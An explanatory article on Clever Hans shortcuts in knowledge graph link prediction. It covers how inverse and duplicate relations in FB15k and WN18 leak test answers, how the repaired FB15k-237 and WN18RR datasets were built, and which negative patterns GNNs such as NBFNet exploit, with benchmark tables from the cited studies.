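# Clever Hans shortcuts in link prediction: relations that give the answer away

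## Link prediction, and how a relation can give the answer away

Link prediction, also called knowledge graph completion, is the task of filling in missing facts in a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Beethoven, profession, composer). Even the largest graphs, which hold billions of facts, are missing many. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, cite figures showing that in Freebase, a general-purpose graph popular in research, over 70% of people have no recorded place of birth and over 99% have no recorded ethnicity. In a biomedical graph, the missing fact may be that an existing drug works against a disease nobody has tried it on.

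A link predictor should infer a missing fact from the other facts in the graph, but sometimes one of those facts gives the answer away. Suppose the hidden fact is that a certain drug treats a certain disease, and the graph also holds an edge, under another name, recording that regulators approved the drug for that disease. A model that copies approvals will answer correctly without inferring anything about drugs or diseases. The approval relation is a leaking relation, meaning that its edges reveal the hidden fact without the inference that the benchmark's makers wanted to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The copying rule is a shortcut because it fails when the approval edge is missing.

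Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do sums but was watching for slight movements his questioners made unknowingly. Machine learning researchers borrowed the horse's name, and in link prediction a Clever Hans effect is a right answer that comes from a cue other than the one being tested.

### Queries, scores and ranks

A test question hides one end of a known fact, called the target triple. The model receives (head, relation, ?) and has to find the tail, or (?, relation, tail) and has to find the head. It scores every entity in the graph as a candidate for the missing end and answers with the highest-scoring one.

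One of the simplest scoring functions belongs to TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced. TransE is an embedding model: it learns one vector for each entity and one for each relation. Adding the relation's vector to the head's vector should land close to the tail's vector, so the score is the distance by which the sum misses, with a minus sign in front:

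f(h, r, t) = −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

A perfect fit scores 0 and everything else scores lower. Training starts from random vectors. The algorithm takes a true triple, swaps its head or tail for a random entity to make a presumably false one, and adjusts the vectors so that the true triple scores higher than the false one by a set margin.

Suppose "treats" and "approved_for" join mostly the same pairs of drugs and diseases. For each shared pair, TransE's training pulls both **h** + **treats** and **h** + **approved_for** towards the same **t**, so the two relation vectors end up nearly equal. If we hide one "treats" fact but leave its "approved_for" twin in the training data, the twin still brings **h** + **approved_for** close to **t**. Because **treats** is almost the same vector, the hidden fact also scores close to 0, even though the model needs no information about the disease's biology.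 TransE does this imperfectly when one drug treats many diseases, because the formula pulls all those diseases towards a single point. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2020) explains this limitation.

A graph neural network (GNN) can use the twin more directly. It scores triples by passing information along the edges of the input graph, which is the set of edges a model may read when it scores a target triple. For an embedding model, the training triples serve as the input graph, but they affect its answers only through the vectors learned in training. Deleting an edge from a GNN's input can therefore change its answer immediately, while an embedding model must be retrained before the deletion has any effect.

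Raw scores aren't comparable across models, so evaluators compare ranks. They sort all candidates by score and note the position of the correct one. A query can have several true answers, as when a drug treats both asthma and eczema, and a model should not be penalized for ranking another true answer above the one being tested. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed removing the other known true answers from the list before ranking, which is now called filtered ranking. Evaluators also need a rule for ties. Rossi and colleagues point out that if the correct answer always gets the best position among tied candidates, a model that gives every entity the same score will get a perfect result.

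Link prediction papers often report two metrics. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top k. Three queries with ranks 1, 2 and 10 give an MRR of (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53, a Hits@1 of one third and a Hits@10 of 1. MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. Moving an answer from second place to first raises its reciprocal rank by 0.5, while moving it from tenth to second raises it by only 0.4. A copied answer tends to rank first, where it adds the most to MRR. Ali and colleagues call the averaging in MRR statistically incorrect because reciprocal ranks form an ordinal scale, though they add that researchers often use MRR anyway to decide when to stop training.

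### Why validation scores share the leak

Researchers divide a benchmark's triples into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to make choices such as how long to train, how many dimensions the vectors should have and which model to keep. They compute the published score on the test set, which should play no part in those choices.

Researchers choose link prediction models by how well they score on validation queries, regardless of why they score well. Bordes and colleagues used validation performance to pick TransE's learning rate, margin and number of dimensions, and to decide when to stop training. Seven years later, Ali and colleagues ran separate searches for more than 1,000 configurations, each trying up to 100 sets of hyperparameters, with early stopping on the validation set.

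The split is usually made at random, without regard to twins. If every "treats" fact in a graph has an "approved_for" twin, and 80% of all triples go to training, 10% to validation and 10% to test, then each "treats" fact in validation or test has an 80% chance that its twin is in training. With 5,000 such queries in each set, the shares with a twin in training will usually differ by about a percentage point or less. The leak therefore affects both sets about equally, and a model that copies twins will do about equally well on both.

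This is why agreement between validation and test scores doesn't rule out a leak. A held-out test set can expose a model tuned to quirks of the validation queries, because the model will do worse on new ones. But a leak is a regularity of the whole dataset, so it can raise both scores. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) relies on this regularity to detect inverse relations, which state the same fact backwards. The paper assumes that inverse relations are spread at random over the training, validation and test sets, so it lowers its detection threshold from 0.99 by the share of triples held out. With 20% held out, two relations count as inverses if at least 79% of their training triples match, because even perfect inverses would match on only about 80% after the split.

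Geirhos and colleagues argue that, in general, if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, no test score can distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut that works equally well on that distribution. Random splitting produces test data of this kind. For example, their toy network sorts stars from moons by position in the picture, and its ordinary test score does not reveal this. Telling the two rules apart requires data that differ systematically from the training data.

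Models often learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives reasons why. Training minimises prediction error without constraining how the model does it, so the model tends to learn whichever rule is easier. It also tends to learn the shortcut when the intended features are noisier than the cue. Both conditions fit the drug case well. An approval edge is one step long and nearly always right, while a chain from drug to gene to disease is longer and will often point to the wrong disease.

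### A worked example with invented numbers

This example is invented, including the models. A researcher has 100 validation queries of the form (drug, treats, ?). For 80 of them, the input graph contains a twin edge, "approved_for", between the drug and the disease that answers the query. The researcher compares two models, both of which use the input graph when scoring.

Model A copies approvals. It ranks the right disease 1st when the twin is present and 10th when the twin is absent, so its MRR is (80 × 1 + 20 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.82.

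Model B follows paths from the drug to the genes it acts on, and from those genes to diseases, without using approvals. It ranks the right disease 2nd every time, so its MRR is 0.50.

A researcher who chooses by validation MRR keeps A and discards B. If the test set came from the same random split, A also scores about 0.82 there, and the researcher reports that figure in the paper.

If we delete the 80 twin edges and run the same 100 queries again, Model A ranks every correct answer 10th and its score falls by 0.72 to 0.10. Model B still scores 0.50. Model A's entire loss comes from a single relation. With real models, the cause of a loss is harder to identify because deleting edges can hurt a model for unrelated reasons, so the test needs controls.

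The other way to expose A is to refactor the relation types by merging "treats" and "approved_for" into one relation. After the merge, 80 of the target triples are already in the input graph, so the researcher drops those queries. On the remaining 20, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.50, which supports the same conclusion as before. In practice, this result would be harder to interpret because merging changes the set of test queries. The 20 drugs without a recorded approval may well be more obscure than the 80 that have one, so part of a real model's drop in score could come from harder queries.

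*KGATE* (2026), a training environment for embedding models, automates some of this. It looks for three types of suspicious relation: near-duplicates, near-duplicates with head and tail reversed, and relations that link every head in one group to every tail in another. It then splits the data and removes the leaked triples from the training set. In the invented example, this would remove the 80 approvals and keep all 100 queries, so Model A would have to learn some other rule from the remaining data.

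The wrong model, A, can win even when fewer than half the queries have a twin. If a share p of the queries have one, A scores p + 0.1 × (1 − p), which exceeds B's 0.50 once p is above 4/9. In a benchmark of 100 queries, 45 twins are enough.

The comparison depends on the choice of metric. Hits@10 would have shown no difference between the models and no effect from the deletion, since both models place every answer in the top ten and so score 1.00 before and after it. The average rank (lower is better) would have favoured B from the start, at 2.0 against A's 2.8, but only by luck. If A's fallback guesses had put the answer 5th instead of 10th, its average rank would have been 1.8 and it would have won on that measure too.

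The twin relation has counterparts in real datasets. *VitaGraph* (2025), which rebuilds a biomedical knowledge graph, found that the original dataset could store the same interaction under several relation names, and that its splits leaked substantially in the drug repurposing task. Large drops in score after masking also occur in practice. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports on a classifier that predicted the polarity of evidence from a GNN's representations. It scored a perfect 1.0000 on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one, because the target relations had been left in the graph. Masking those relations in both directions lowered its AUC to 0.8535, level with a simple cosine-similarity baseline.

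### Which sets contain the leak

The researcher in the example could delete the twins because she knew about them. Whether anyone finds out about a leak depends on where it is. The table extends the example's invented numbers. "In use" means a query about a fact that the graph really lacks, with no approval on record either. Model B scores 0.50 in every column.

| Sets whose queries have twins | Model A, validation | Model A, test | Model A, in use | Model kept after validation |
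|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and test | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.10 | A |
| Training and validation | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A |
| Training only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | B |

When only the training set leaks, the model learns to rely on a cue that is absent from the validation and test sets. Validation can reveal this, because A scores only 0.10 and the researcher keeps B. But if every candidate learned the cue, the researcher has only damaged models to choose from and may conclude that the task is hard.

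Some direct evidence on this kind of mismatch comes from a neighbouring field, relational foundation models, which make predictions about database records from labelled examples supplied with the query. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) added columns derived from the answer to those examples but not to the queries. On one dataset, rel-trial, macro-F1 (a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the classes) fell from 0.500 to 0.435. On another, rel-avito, it did not change, although a separate check confirmed that the columns were predictive when both the examples and the queries included them. The leak does harm only when the model relies on the leaked column. A second 2026 paper with the same main title, subtitled *Model Dependence and Evaluation Reliability*, adds that a model that performs well on clean data is not necessarily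 robust to the leak, and that the leak can change which of two models a researcher would prefer. The mechanism is similar enough to that in link prediction to take seriously, but these experiments used tables and labelled examples, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

If the leak is in the training and validation sets but not the test set, the model's score collapses at test time. This can happen when the test set has a separate origin, such as a later release of the database, or when someone cleans the test queries and forgets the validation queries. Model A is selected with a validation score of 0.82 and then scores 0.10 on the test set. The drop appears before anyone has relied on the model, but it could be misdiagnosed. Data from a later release differ in many ways, so someone might conclude that the new facts are harder. Deleting the twins from the validation queries would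 show that the leak was the cause, because A would then fall to 0.10 on the old facts too.

When the leak is in the training, validation and test sets, the model scores 0.82 on both validation and test, and fails only when somebody uses it to look for facts that are really missing. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes Clever Hans predictors in general as doing well on their own test sets and failing in the real world, and *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) likewise finds that the errors typically surface only after deployment. For knowledge graphs, Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, attribute the failure to leakage, which they define as training on features that the model will not have when it makes real predictions. If curators always enter two relations as a pair, one will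 never already be in the graph when the other needs to be predicted.

That definition is open to a fair objection. If approvals reach the database months before anyone enters the matching "treats" edges, copying approvals is a sensible way to fill the gap, and A is the better tool. Akrami and colleagues allow for such cases. They note that predicting one relation from another can be worthwhile when the two merely correlate or enter the graph at different times. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* agrees that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the task. Whether a relation leaks the answer therefore depends on what the predictions are for, which the graph alone doesn't show. Someone searching for new uses of old drugs is looking precisely where no approval exists, so A's 0.82 is worthless to them. FB15k and WN18, the datasets on which researchers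 almost always evaluated embedding models, also fail when judged by what the predictions are for, and their test scores gave little sign of it.

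## Inverse and duplicate relations in FB15k and WN18

Bordes and colleagues built FB15k and WN18 in 2013 to test TransE. FB15k is a subset of Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, and much of it concerns films, actors, awards and sport. WN18 comes from WordNet, a database of English in which each entity is a set of synonyms and relations are links such as "is a kind of" or "is part of". It has 40,943 entities but only 18 relations. Bordes and colleagues split FB15k's 592,213 triples at random and put 483,142 of them in the training set. They held out 10,000 of WN18's 151,442 triples.

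### The same fact in both directions

Both source databases store many facts twice, once in each direction. A hypernym is a more general term and a hyponym a more specific one, so WordNet contains both (sunflower, hypernym, flower) and (flower, hyponym, sunflower). Akrami and colleagues count 14 of WN18's 18 relations that form such pairs. Three more are symmetric, so each is its own inverse. For example, verb_group links "begin" to "start" and "start" to "begin".

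Freebase was designed to record two triples whenever someone added a fact, one in each direction. For example, one triple links the film *A Room With a View* to its director, James Ivory, and another links Ivory to the film. A special relation named reverse_property marked which relations were inverses of each other.

When a random split puts one triple of an inverse pair in the test set and the other in the training set, a model can answer the test question by reversing the training triple.

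### How an embedding model learns a reversal

An embedding model has to encode the reversal in its relation vectors because it doesn't look triples up. In TransE, if the model has to satisfy **h** + **r₁** ≈ **t** for a fact and **t** + **r₂** ≈ **h** for its reverse, then **r₂** has to be close to −**r₁**. With one-dimensional vectors, for example, sunflower might be at 2 and flower at 5, which makes hypernym +3 and hyponym −3. If (oak, hypernym, tree) is in the training set and (tree, hyponym, oak) is in the test set, training places tree 3 above oak, so subtracting 3 from tree gives oak.

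TransE can't model symmetric relations well, because the relation vector **r** would have to equal its own negative, which makes it zero. When **r** is near zero, the entity closest to **h** + **r** is **h** itself, so the correct answer tends to rank second. TransE also does poorly on hyponyms, because one head can have many tails. Both problems probably contribute to the gap between TransE's scores on WN18, where Akrami and colleagues measured a Hits@10 of 86.0% but a Hits@1 of 31.1%.

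Later models handle reversal better. DistMult multiplies the head, relation and tail vectors together number by number and adds up the products, so its score stays the same when head and tail change places. If hypernym and hyponym have the same vector, raising the score of one triple also raises the score of its reverse. However, DistMult also gives "a flower is a kind of sunflower" the same score as "a sunflower is a kind of flower". ComplEx avoids this by using complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Two of the four terms in its score, taken together, change sign when head and tail change places, and both contain the imaginary part of the relation vector. Reversing the sign of that part therefore produces the exact inverse relation.

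RotatE represents a relation as a rotation, with one angle for each dimension. Its score is f(h, r, t) = −‖**h** ∘ **r** − **t**‖², where ∘ multiplies the vectors element by element. The inverse relation rotates each dimension back by the same angle. A symmetric relation can rotate dimensions by 180 degrees, so that applying it twice gives the original vector while the head and tail still have different embeddings.

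In each of these models, one relationship between two relation vectors is enough to answer every test question whose reverse was in training.

### A lookup beats the embeddings

*Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (Toutanova and Chen, 2015) showed how little a model needs to do well on the two datasets. Its model has no entity vectors. It scores a candidate triple by checking whether the training set already joins the two entities by some other relation, in either direction. Training gives each combination of relations a weight, so a hyponym link from flower to sunflower can count heavily in favour of a hypernym link from sunflower to flower. When no training triple joins the two entities, the model has no evidence for scoring the candidate.

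On FB15k this lookup reached an MRR of 0.779, against 0.562 for the best embedding model that Toutanova and Chen trained under the same conditions. On WN18 it reached 0.938, against 0.890 for the best embedding result they could cite. Hits@10 was much closer, at 80.4% against 79.7% on FB15k and 93.9% against 94.2% on WN18, so the embedding models usually had the right answer in their top ten but were worse at ranking it first. I'd expect that of a model that approximates a lookup with vectors, but it surprised Toutanova and Chen, whose embeddings had up to 1,000 dimensions.

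The dataset statistics explain the result. Some training triple already joins the same two entities for 80.9% of FB15k's test triples and 94.0% of WN18's. The lookup's Hits@10 is within half a percentage point of those shares on both datasets.

### The inverse model

Researchers kept publishing FB15k and WN18 results after 2015. Dettmers and colleagues suggest in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that this was because Toutanova and Chen had not investigated how severe the problem was. That is a little unfair, since Toutanova and Chen's 2015 paper gives both the counts and the lookup's scores. But the demonstration by Dettmers and colleagues is more direct, because their "inverse model" learns only which relations are reverses of each other.

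Before testing, the inverse model checks how often a training triple (s, r₁, o) comes with a matching (o, r₂, s) for each pair of relations r₁ and r₂. It treats the two as inverses if this frequency reaches a threshold, which allows for held-out triples and is about 0.81 for FB15k and 0.92 for WN18. At test time, the model searches outside the test set for reverses of the target triple. If it finds one, the target ranks first. If it finds several (k), the target gets a random rank among the top k. If it finds none, the target gets a random rank.

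The table compares the scores with those of other models of the time. ConvE is the neural network Dettmers and colleagues introduced, R-GCN is a GNN, and the Gaifman model learns from features of an entity's neighbourhood.

| Model | WN18 MRR | WN18 Hits@1 | WN18 Hits@10 | FB15k MRR | FB15k Hits@1 | FB15k Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.822 | 0.728 | 0.936 | 0.654 | 0.546 | 0.824 |
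| ComplEx | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.947 | 0.692 | 0.599 | 0.840 |
| Gaifman | – | 0.761 | 0.939 | – | 0.692 | 0.842 |
| ANALOGY | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.947 | 0.725 | 0.646 | 0.854 |
| R-GCN | 0.814 | 0.697 | 0.964 | 0.696 | 0.601 | 0.842 |
| ConvE | 0.943 | 0.935 | 0.956 | 0.657 | 0.558 | 0.831 |
| Inverse model | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.660 |

On WN18 the inverse model has the best MRR and Hits@1 and ties with R-GCN on Hits@10. The paper's abstract claims state-of-the-art results on both WN18 and FB15k, but on FB15k three models in the table have a higher MRR than the inverse model, and the Gaifman model has a higher Hits@1. Some of these numbers changed between versions of the paper. A bug fix in March 2018 slightly lowered the inverse model's FB15k results, which probably explains why Akrami and colleagues quote its Hits@1 there as 68.9%. Dettmers also reported that he could not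 reproduce ConvE's original FB15k scores, which included an MRR of 0.745.

The inverse model's three FB15k scores are almost identical because it either finds the answer or guesses. Its mean rank of 2,501 is close to what random guessing on a third of the queries would produce. ConvE's mean rank is 51, so the neural models had learned something about the facts that the inverse model didn't capture.

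### Why the leakage counts differ

Toutanova and Chen's 94% and 81% are the shares of test triples whose two entities have any other link in training, in either direction. Later papers often misreport them as the shares of inverse triples. Dettmers and colleagues describe the figures as leakage through inverse relations. Ali and colleagues write that about 81% of FB15k's test triples are inverses of training triples, but the condition they then give also includes links in the same direction.

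Akrami and colleagues counted only true reverses. For FB15k, they identified these using Freebase's own reverse_property labels. They compared FB15k with old Freebase snapshots and took the labels from one dated 5 May 2013, which contains 99.54% of FB15k's triples. They found that 41,529 of the 59,071 test triples (70.3%) have their reverse in the training set. For WN18, the count is 4,658 of 5,000 (93.2%).

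The gap on FB15k is about 6,300 test triples. Near-duplicate relations, including reversed ones, can account for at most 4,548 of them. The other 1,700 or so must involve relations that tend to link the same entities. For instance, many people die in the city where they were born, but place of birth and place of death are different facts, so predicting one from the other is a real, if unreliable, inference. The 81% figure therefore overstates the leak if readers take it to mean stored copies of the answer.

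The size of the split also affects the counts. WN18's training set holds 93.4% of its triples, and 93.2% of test triples have their reverse there. Those figures would be nearly equal if almost every triple in WN18 had a reverse in the dataset and the random split put most of the reverses in training. A researcher who held out half of WN18 would report a leak of around 50% from the same data. On FB15k, another 4,992 test triples have their reverse in the test set, where the model can't learn from it.

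### Duplicates and relations that link everything to everything

Reverse pairs are not the only redundancy that Akrami and colleagues found. Their test for duplicates compares the sets of entity pairs that two relations join. Writing T₁ and T₂ for those sets, they call r₁ and r₂ duplicates if

|T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁| > 0.8 and |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₂| > 0.8.

Two relations count as duplicates only if the head-tail pairs they have in common make up a large share of both, so a small relation contained in a much bigger one is not a duplicate of it. Two relations are reverse duplicates if they pass the same test after head and tail are swapped in every pair of one of them.

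One FB15k relation gives the position a footballer has played over his career, and another gives his position on a particular team. Most footballers never change position, so the two relations share most of their player-position pairs (87% of one relation's pairs and 97% of the other's). The second relation exists because Freebase stores a fact with more than two participants, such as a player's position on a team, as a central node linked to each participant. FB15k leaves out these nodes but has relations that link the participants directly. Such relations account for 396,148 of its triples, about two thirds, and appear in 80 of the 84 duplicate pairs and 63 of the 67 reverse-duplicate pairs.

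A Cartesian product relation joins every head in one group to every tail in another. Freebase's climate relation links cities to months, because the database records temperatures for each month. With the temperatures gone, the question left for the model is whether Tokyo has a climate in January. Akrami and colleagues flag a relation as Cartesian if it contains more than 80% of the triples it could contain, that is, if

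|r| / (|S| × |O|) > 0.8,

where |r| is its number of triples and |S| and |O| are the numbers of distinct heads and tails. They found 142 such relations in FB15k.

A rule that predicts every possible pair does well on these relations but doesn't always beat an embedding model. On nine of them, with FB15k as the ground truth, the rule's MRR is higher than TransE's on five, lower on three and equal on one. The 142 relations contain only 13,038 triples, about 2% of the dataset, so they cannot have inflated FB15k scores nearly as much as the reverse pairs did.

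Akrami and colleagues also built a simple rule that looks for relations overlapping by more than 80%. It reached a filtered Hits@1 of 71.6% on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18, while the best embedding models in their experiments reached 73.8% and 94.6%. A lookup limited to the training set seemingly could not reach 96.4% on WN18, because only 93.2% of test triples have a reverse in training. The rule may also use the validation set, as Dettmers and colleagues' inverse model does. Training and validation together contain 96.7% of WN18's triples.

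A low score for the inverse model rules out only reversed copies, because the model can't detect overlap in the same direction. Rossi and colleagues infer from the model's poor score on YAGO3-10, a larger dataset derived from Wikipedia and WordNet, that YAGO3-10 should not have the same leakage problem. But its two largest relations, isAffiliatedTo and playsFor, join mostly the same players to the same teams. Akrami and colleagues found that 2,561 of the 5,000 test triples in YAGO3-10 have a duplicate in training, and their simple rule reached a Hits@1 of 51.6%, higher than any embedding model they ran.

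### How far the models fell

Akrami and colleagues tested how much the models had depended on redundancy by running them on the original datasets and on two reduced versions. FB15k-237 keeps one relation from each redundant group, and WN18RR keeps one from each reverse pair. The table gives filtered MRR. AMIE, in the last row, is a rule-mining system with no embeddings.

| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
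|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.521 | 0.224 |
| TransH | 0.346 | 0.290 | 0.570 | 0.224 |
| TransR | 0.471 | 0.314 | 0.583 | 0.235 |
| TransD | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.569 | 0.219 |
| DistMult | 0.423 | 0.238 | 0.759 | 0.371 |
| ComplEx | 0.516 | 0.249 | 0.902 | 0.398 |
| ConvE | 0.698 | 0.305 | 0.945 | 0.429 |
| RotatE | 0.791 | 0.337 | 0.950 | 0.476 |
| TuckER | 0.790 | 0.355 | 0.950 | 0.451 |
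| AMIE | 0.797 | 0.308 | 0.940 | 0.357 |

Every model scores lower on the reduced datasets, and the ranking changes. On FB15k, ComplEx beats TransE by 0.125, and by more in another implementation that Akrami and colleagues tried. On FB15k-237, TransE beats ComplEx by 0.039, and the best model, TuckER, leads TransE by only 0.067 after years of apparent progress. The simple rule's Hits@1 drops to 1.1% on FB15k-237 but is still 34.8% on WN18RR, which retains the symmetric relations. AMIE's drop shows that the problem is not specific to neural networks, since AMIE mines explicit rules and gained just as much from the redundancy.

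Akrami and colleagues suspected that TransE's successors had improved mostly on redundant triples. They took the test triples on which each successor beat TransE and counted how many had a reverse or duplicate in training. On FB15k, the share was about 78% to 86% when they compared the models by MRR. But between 70% and 78% of all FB15k test triples have a reverse or duplicate in training, so the share for RotatE, ConvE and TuckER is hardly higher than chance would produce. The Hits@1 shares, 91% to 95%, are better evidence. The newer models' particular advantage seems to have been in ranking a copied answer first.

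The drops in the table probably overstate the effect of the leak, because the reduced datasets differ from the originals in other ways. FB15k-237 has 272,115 training triples, compared with 483,142 in FB15k. It also excludes every validation and test triple whose entities were directly linked in training, which removed some fair questions along with the trivial ones. A comparison within FB15k avoids these problems. ConvE scores 0.734 on redundant test triples and 0.454 on the rest. Its score on FB15k-237 is lower still, at 0.305, so part of the drop from 0.698 on FB15k may come from smaller training data or harder questions.

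WN18 allows a cleaner comparison, relation by relation. *LowFER* (Amin, Varanasi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an embedding model of the same name and reported the model's scores for each of the 11 relations that remain in WN18RR.

| Relation | WN18 | WN18RR | Reverse triples in WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypernym | 0.961 | 0.189 | removed |
| has_part | 0.944 | 0.138 | removed |
| member_meronym | 0.930 | 0.155 | removed |
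| member_of_domain_region | 0.885 | 0.060 | removed |
| member_of_domain_usage | 0.917 | 0.025 | removed |
| instance_hypernym | 0.986 | 0.576 | removed |
| synset_domain_topic_of | 0.956 | 0.494 | removed |
| derivationally_related_form | 0.954 | 0.957 | kept (symmetric) |
| verb_group | 0.974 | 0.974 | kept (symmetric) |
| similar_to | 1.0 | 1.0 | kept (symmetric) |
| also_see | 0.638 | 0.627 | no paired relation to remove |

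Scores on the seven relations that lost their inverse in WN18RR fall by 70.6 points on average, and TuckER's scores on the same seven fall by 69.3. Scores on the other four, the symmetric relations and also_see, barely change. If WN18RR were simply harder, or too small to train on, those scores should have fallen too.

Amin and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a severe limitation in modelling asymmetric relations, and propose building background knowledge into the model. But hypernym is just as asymmetric in WN18, where LowFER scores 0.961 on it. The model could represent the relation's direction well when the reversed triples were available to copy.

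### Is an inverse rule cheating?

These models can be defended on the grounds that reversing a relation is a valid inference. If flower is a hypernym of sunflower, then sunflower is a hyponym of flower in every dataset. A model that has learned to reverse hypernym has learned something true about what the word means, whereas Clever Hans relied on a cue that had nothing to do with arithmetic. Amin and colleagues treat the ability to discover types of relation without prior knowledge as a sign of better generalization, and we would surely think less of a link predictor that couldn't reverse a relation.

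Inferring a triple from its reverse is valid but has no use in practice, because Freebase relations are entered in pairs, as Akrami and colleagues point out. If a film's director hasn't been entered in Freebase, the triples in both directions are missing. Only the random split leaves one triple of a pair present and the other missing. WN18's counts support this, since nearly every triple there seems to have its reverse somewhere in the full dataset.

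If a database did have such a gap, a one-line rule could fill it without training and, on WN18, more accurately than an embedding model. Toutanova and Chen took roughly this view when they made their reduced dataset. They assumed the database already contained the facts that follow trivially from symmetry or inverse relations, and tested models on the rest. The inverse rule is still a legitimate inference under this approach, but applying it is not evidence that a model can do anything harder.

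I think the reply succeeds for declared inverses such as film/directed_by and director/film, but it is weaker for other overlapping relations.

 

In YAGO3-10, a quarter of the isAffiliatedTo triples have no matching playsFor triple, so one can be present without the other. A footballer's career position may be on record before anyone has entered his position at a new club. Toutanova and Chen concede that such direct links could be present in a realistic setting. A graph built by software that extracts facts from web pages might also pick up one direction of a relation and miss the other. In all these cases, one has to check how often the inverse or duplicate triple is already in the graph when the fact is missing, because this can't be determined from a relation's name or logic.

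Dettmers and colleagues recommended against using FB15k and WN18, and Akrami and colleagues later concluded that both are completely misleading and that researchers should stop using them. Researchers only partly followed this advice. *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?* (2022) uses the old datasets alongside FB15k-237 and WN18RR. *Knowledge Graph Completion Method Combined With Adaptive Enhanced Semantic Information* (2023) evaluates its method only on WN18 and FB15k, while noting that a simple inversion rule can achieve state-of-the-art results on them.

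## What the repaired datasets still give away

*Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi and Matinata, 2020) describes the two rounds of deletion that produced FB15k-237. Toutanova and Chen started with the 401 most frequent of FB15k's 1,345 relations and dropped those that repeated or inverted another, which left 237. They then removed every validation and test triple whose two entities were already directly linked in the training set by any relation.

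WN18RR had only the first kind of cut, which removed one relation from each of WN18's seven inverse pairs and left 93,003 triples. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* describes this as the same procedure that produced FB15k-237, but *How Does Knowledge Graph Embedding Extrapolate to Unseen Data* (2021) points out that WN18RR has no restriction on linked pairs. WN18RR therefore still contains questions that a model can answer by reversing a symmetric relation, and the inverse model's MRR is 0.35 there, compared with 0.010 on FB15k-237.

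Rossi and Matinata object that the exclusion leaves no way to test whether a model has learned that if A is B's father, then B is A's child. The exclusion also removes test facts that fit useful correlations. Toutanova and Chen's own example is that people who live in a city are likely to work there. If the training set records that a woman lives in Leeds, and she also works there, the exclusion keeps the second fact out of the test set. So whenever a test question asks where she works, the answer is not Leeds. A model that has learned that nobody works where they live will do better on this test set than one that has learned Toutanova and Chen's rule.

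### Scoring well by ruling candidates out

Betz, Stelzner and colleagues (2024) report in *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs* that two GNNs do something very similar to this. NBFNet and its successor A\*Net start at the entity named in the query and pass messages outward along the edges of the training graph, so a candidate's score depends on how the graph connects it to that entity. Betz and colleagues compared the GNNs with a rule-based system that mines rules such as "whoever lives in London speaks English" and learns a weight for each by logistic regression. The GNNs' MRR was about five percentage points higher on both WN18RR and FB15k-237, while the two approaches were level on YAGO3-10.

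The rule-based system can't express that one fact rules out another. To see whether the GNNs could, Betz and colleagues built a toy graph of 100 students walking round a zoo in a circle, each following one other. They removed a single edge, the one from Bobby to Anna, and asked who follows Anna. The only evidence for Bobby over the other students is that they all already follow somebody and nobody follows two people. NBFNet ranked Bobby first in every training run, and A\*Net did so in nearly all of them. The rules and ComplEx did no better than chance. When the researchers made Bobby follow some other student and retrained the GNNs, the GNNs' scores fell sharply.

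WN18RR has the same pattern in its hypernym relation. Each term has at most one hypernym in the training set, and a term that has one there never receives another in the test set. In symbols, for a relation p,

∀x, y: ∃z p(x, z) → ¬p(x, y)

where y is any entity that x isn't already paired with. For the query (?, hypernym, flower), a model can therefore discard every candidate that already has a hypernym. Hypernym accounts for 1,251 of the 3,134 test triples. When the head is the missing part, NBFNet's MRR on them is 0.274 and the rules' is 0.129, and this difference alone produces more than 60% of the overall gap.

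Betz and colleagues then gave the correct answer an extra, false hypernym at test time, one query at a time. NBFNet's MRR on these queries fell from 0.274 to 0.088. Adding a random fact with another relation lowered it only to 0.227, so most of the drop was specific to the hypernym.

The rule-based system also received the pattern, as a feature equal to 1 when a candidate already has a hypernym in the training set. The system learned a large negative weight for this feature. Its MRR on these queries rose to 0.238, and its overall MRR rose from 0.504 to 0.525, closing 45% of the gap to the GNNs' 0.551. Adding similar features for every relation and position raised its overall MRR to 0.534.

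It's hard to call this pattern a fault. Removing the hyponym relation didn't create it, since terms kept as many hypernyms as before. A lexicographer looking for kinds of flower missing from WordNet would also skip terms that already have a place in the hierarchy. The train/test split contributes a little to the pattern, since a term may lack a hypernym in training only because its hypernym went to the test set.

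### A cue that the repair created

On FB15k-237, Betz and colleagues' negative pattern is that two entities linked by any relation in the training set are never linked in the test set. This is Toutanova and Chen's exclusion rule restated as a prediction. It holds for every relation and would hold whatever the triples were about.

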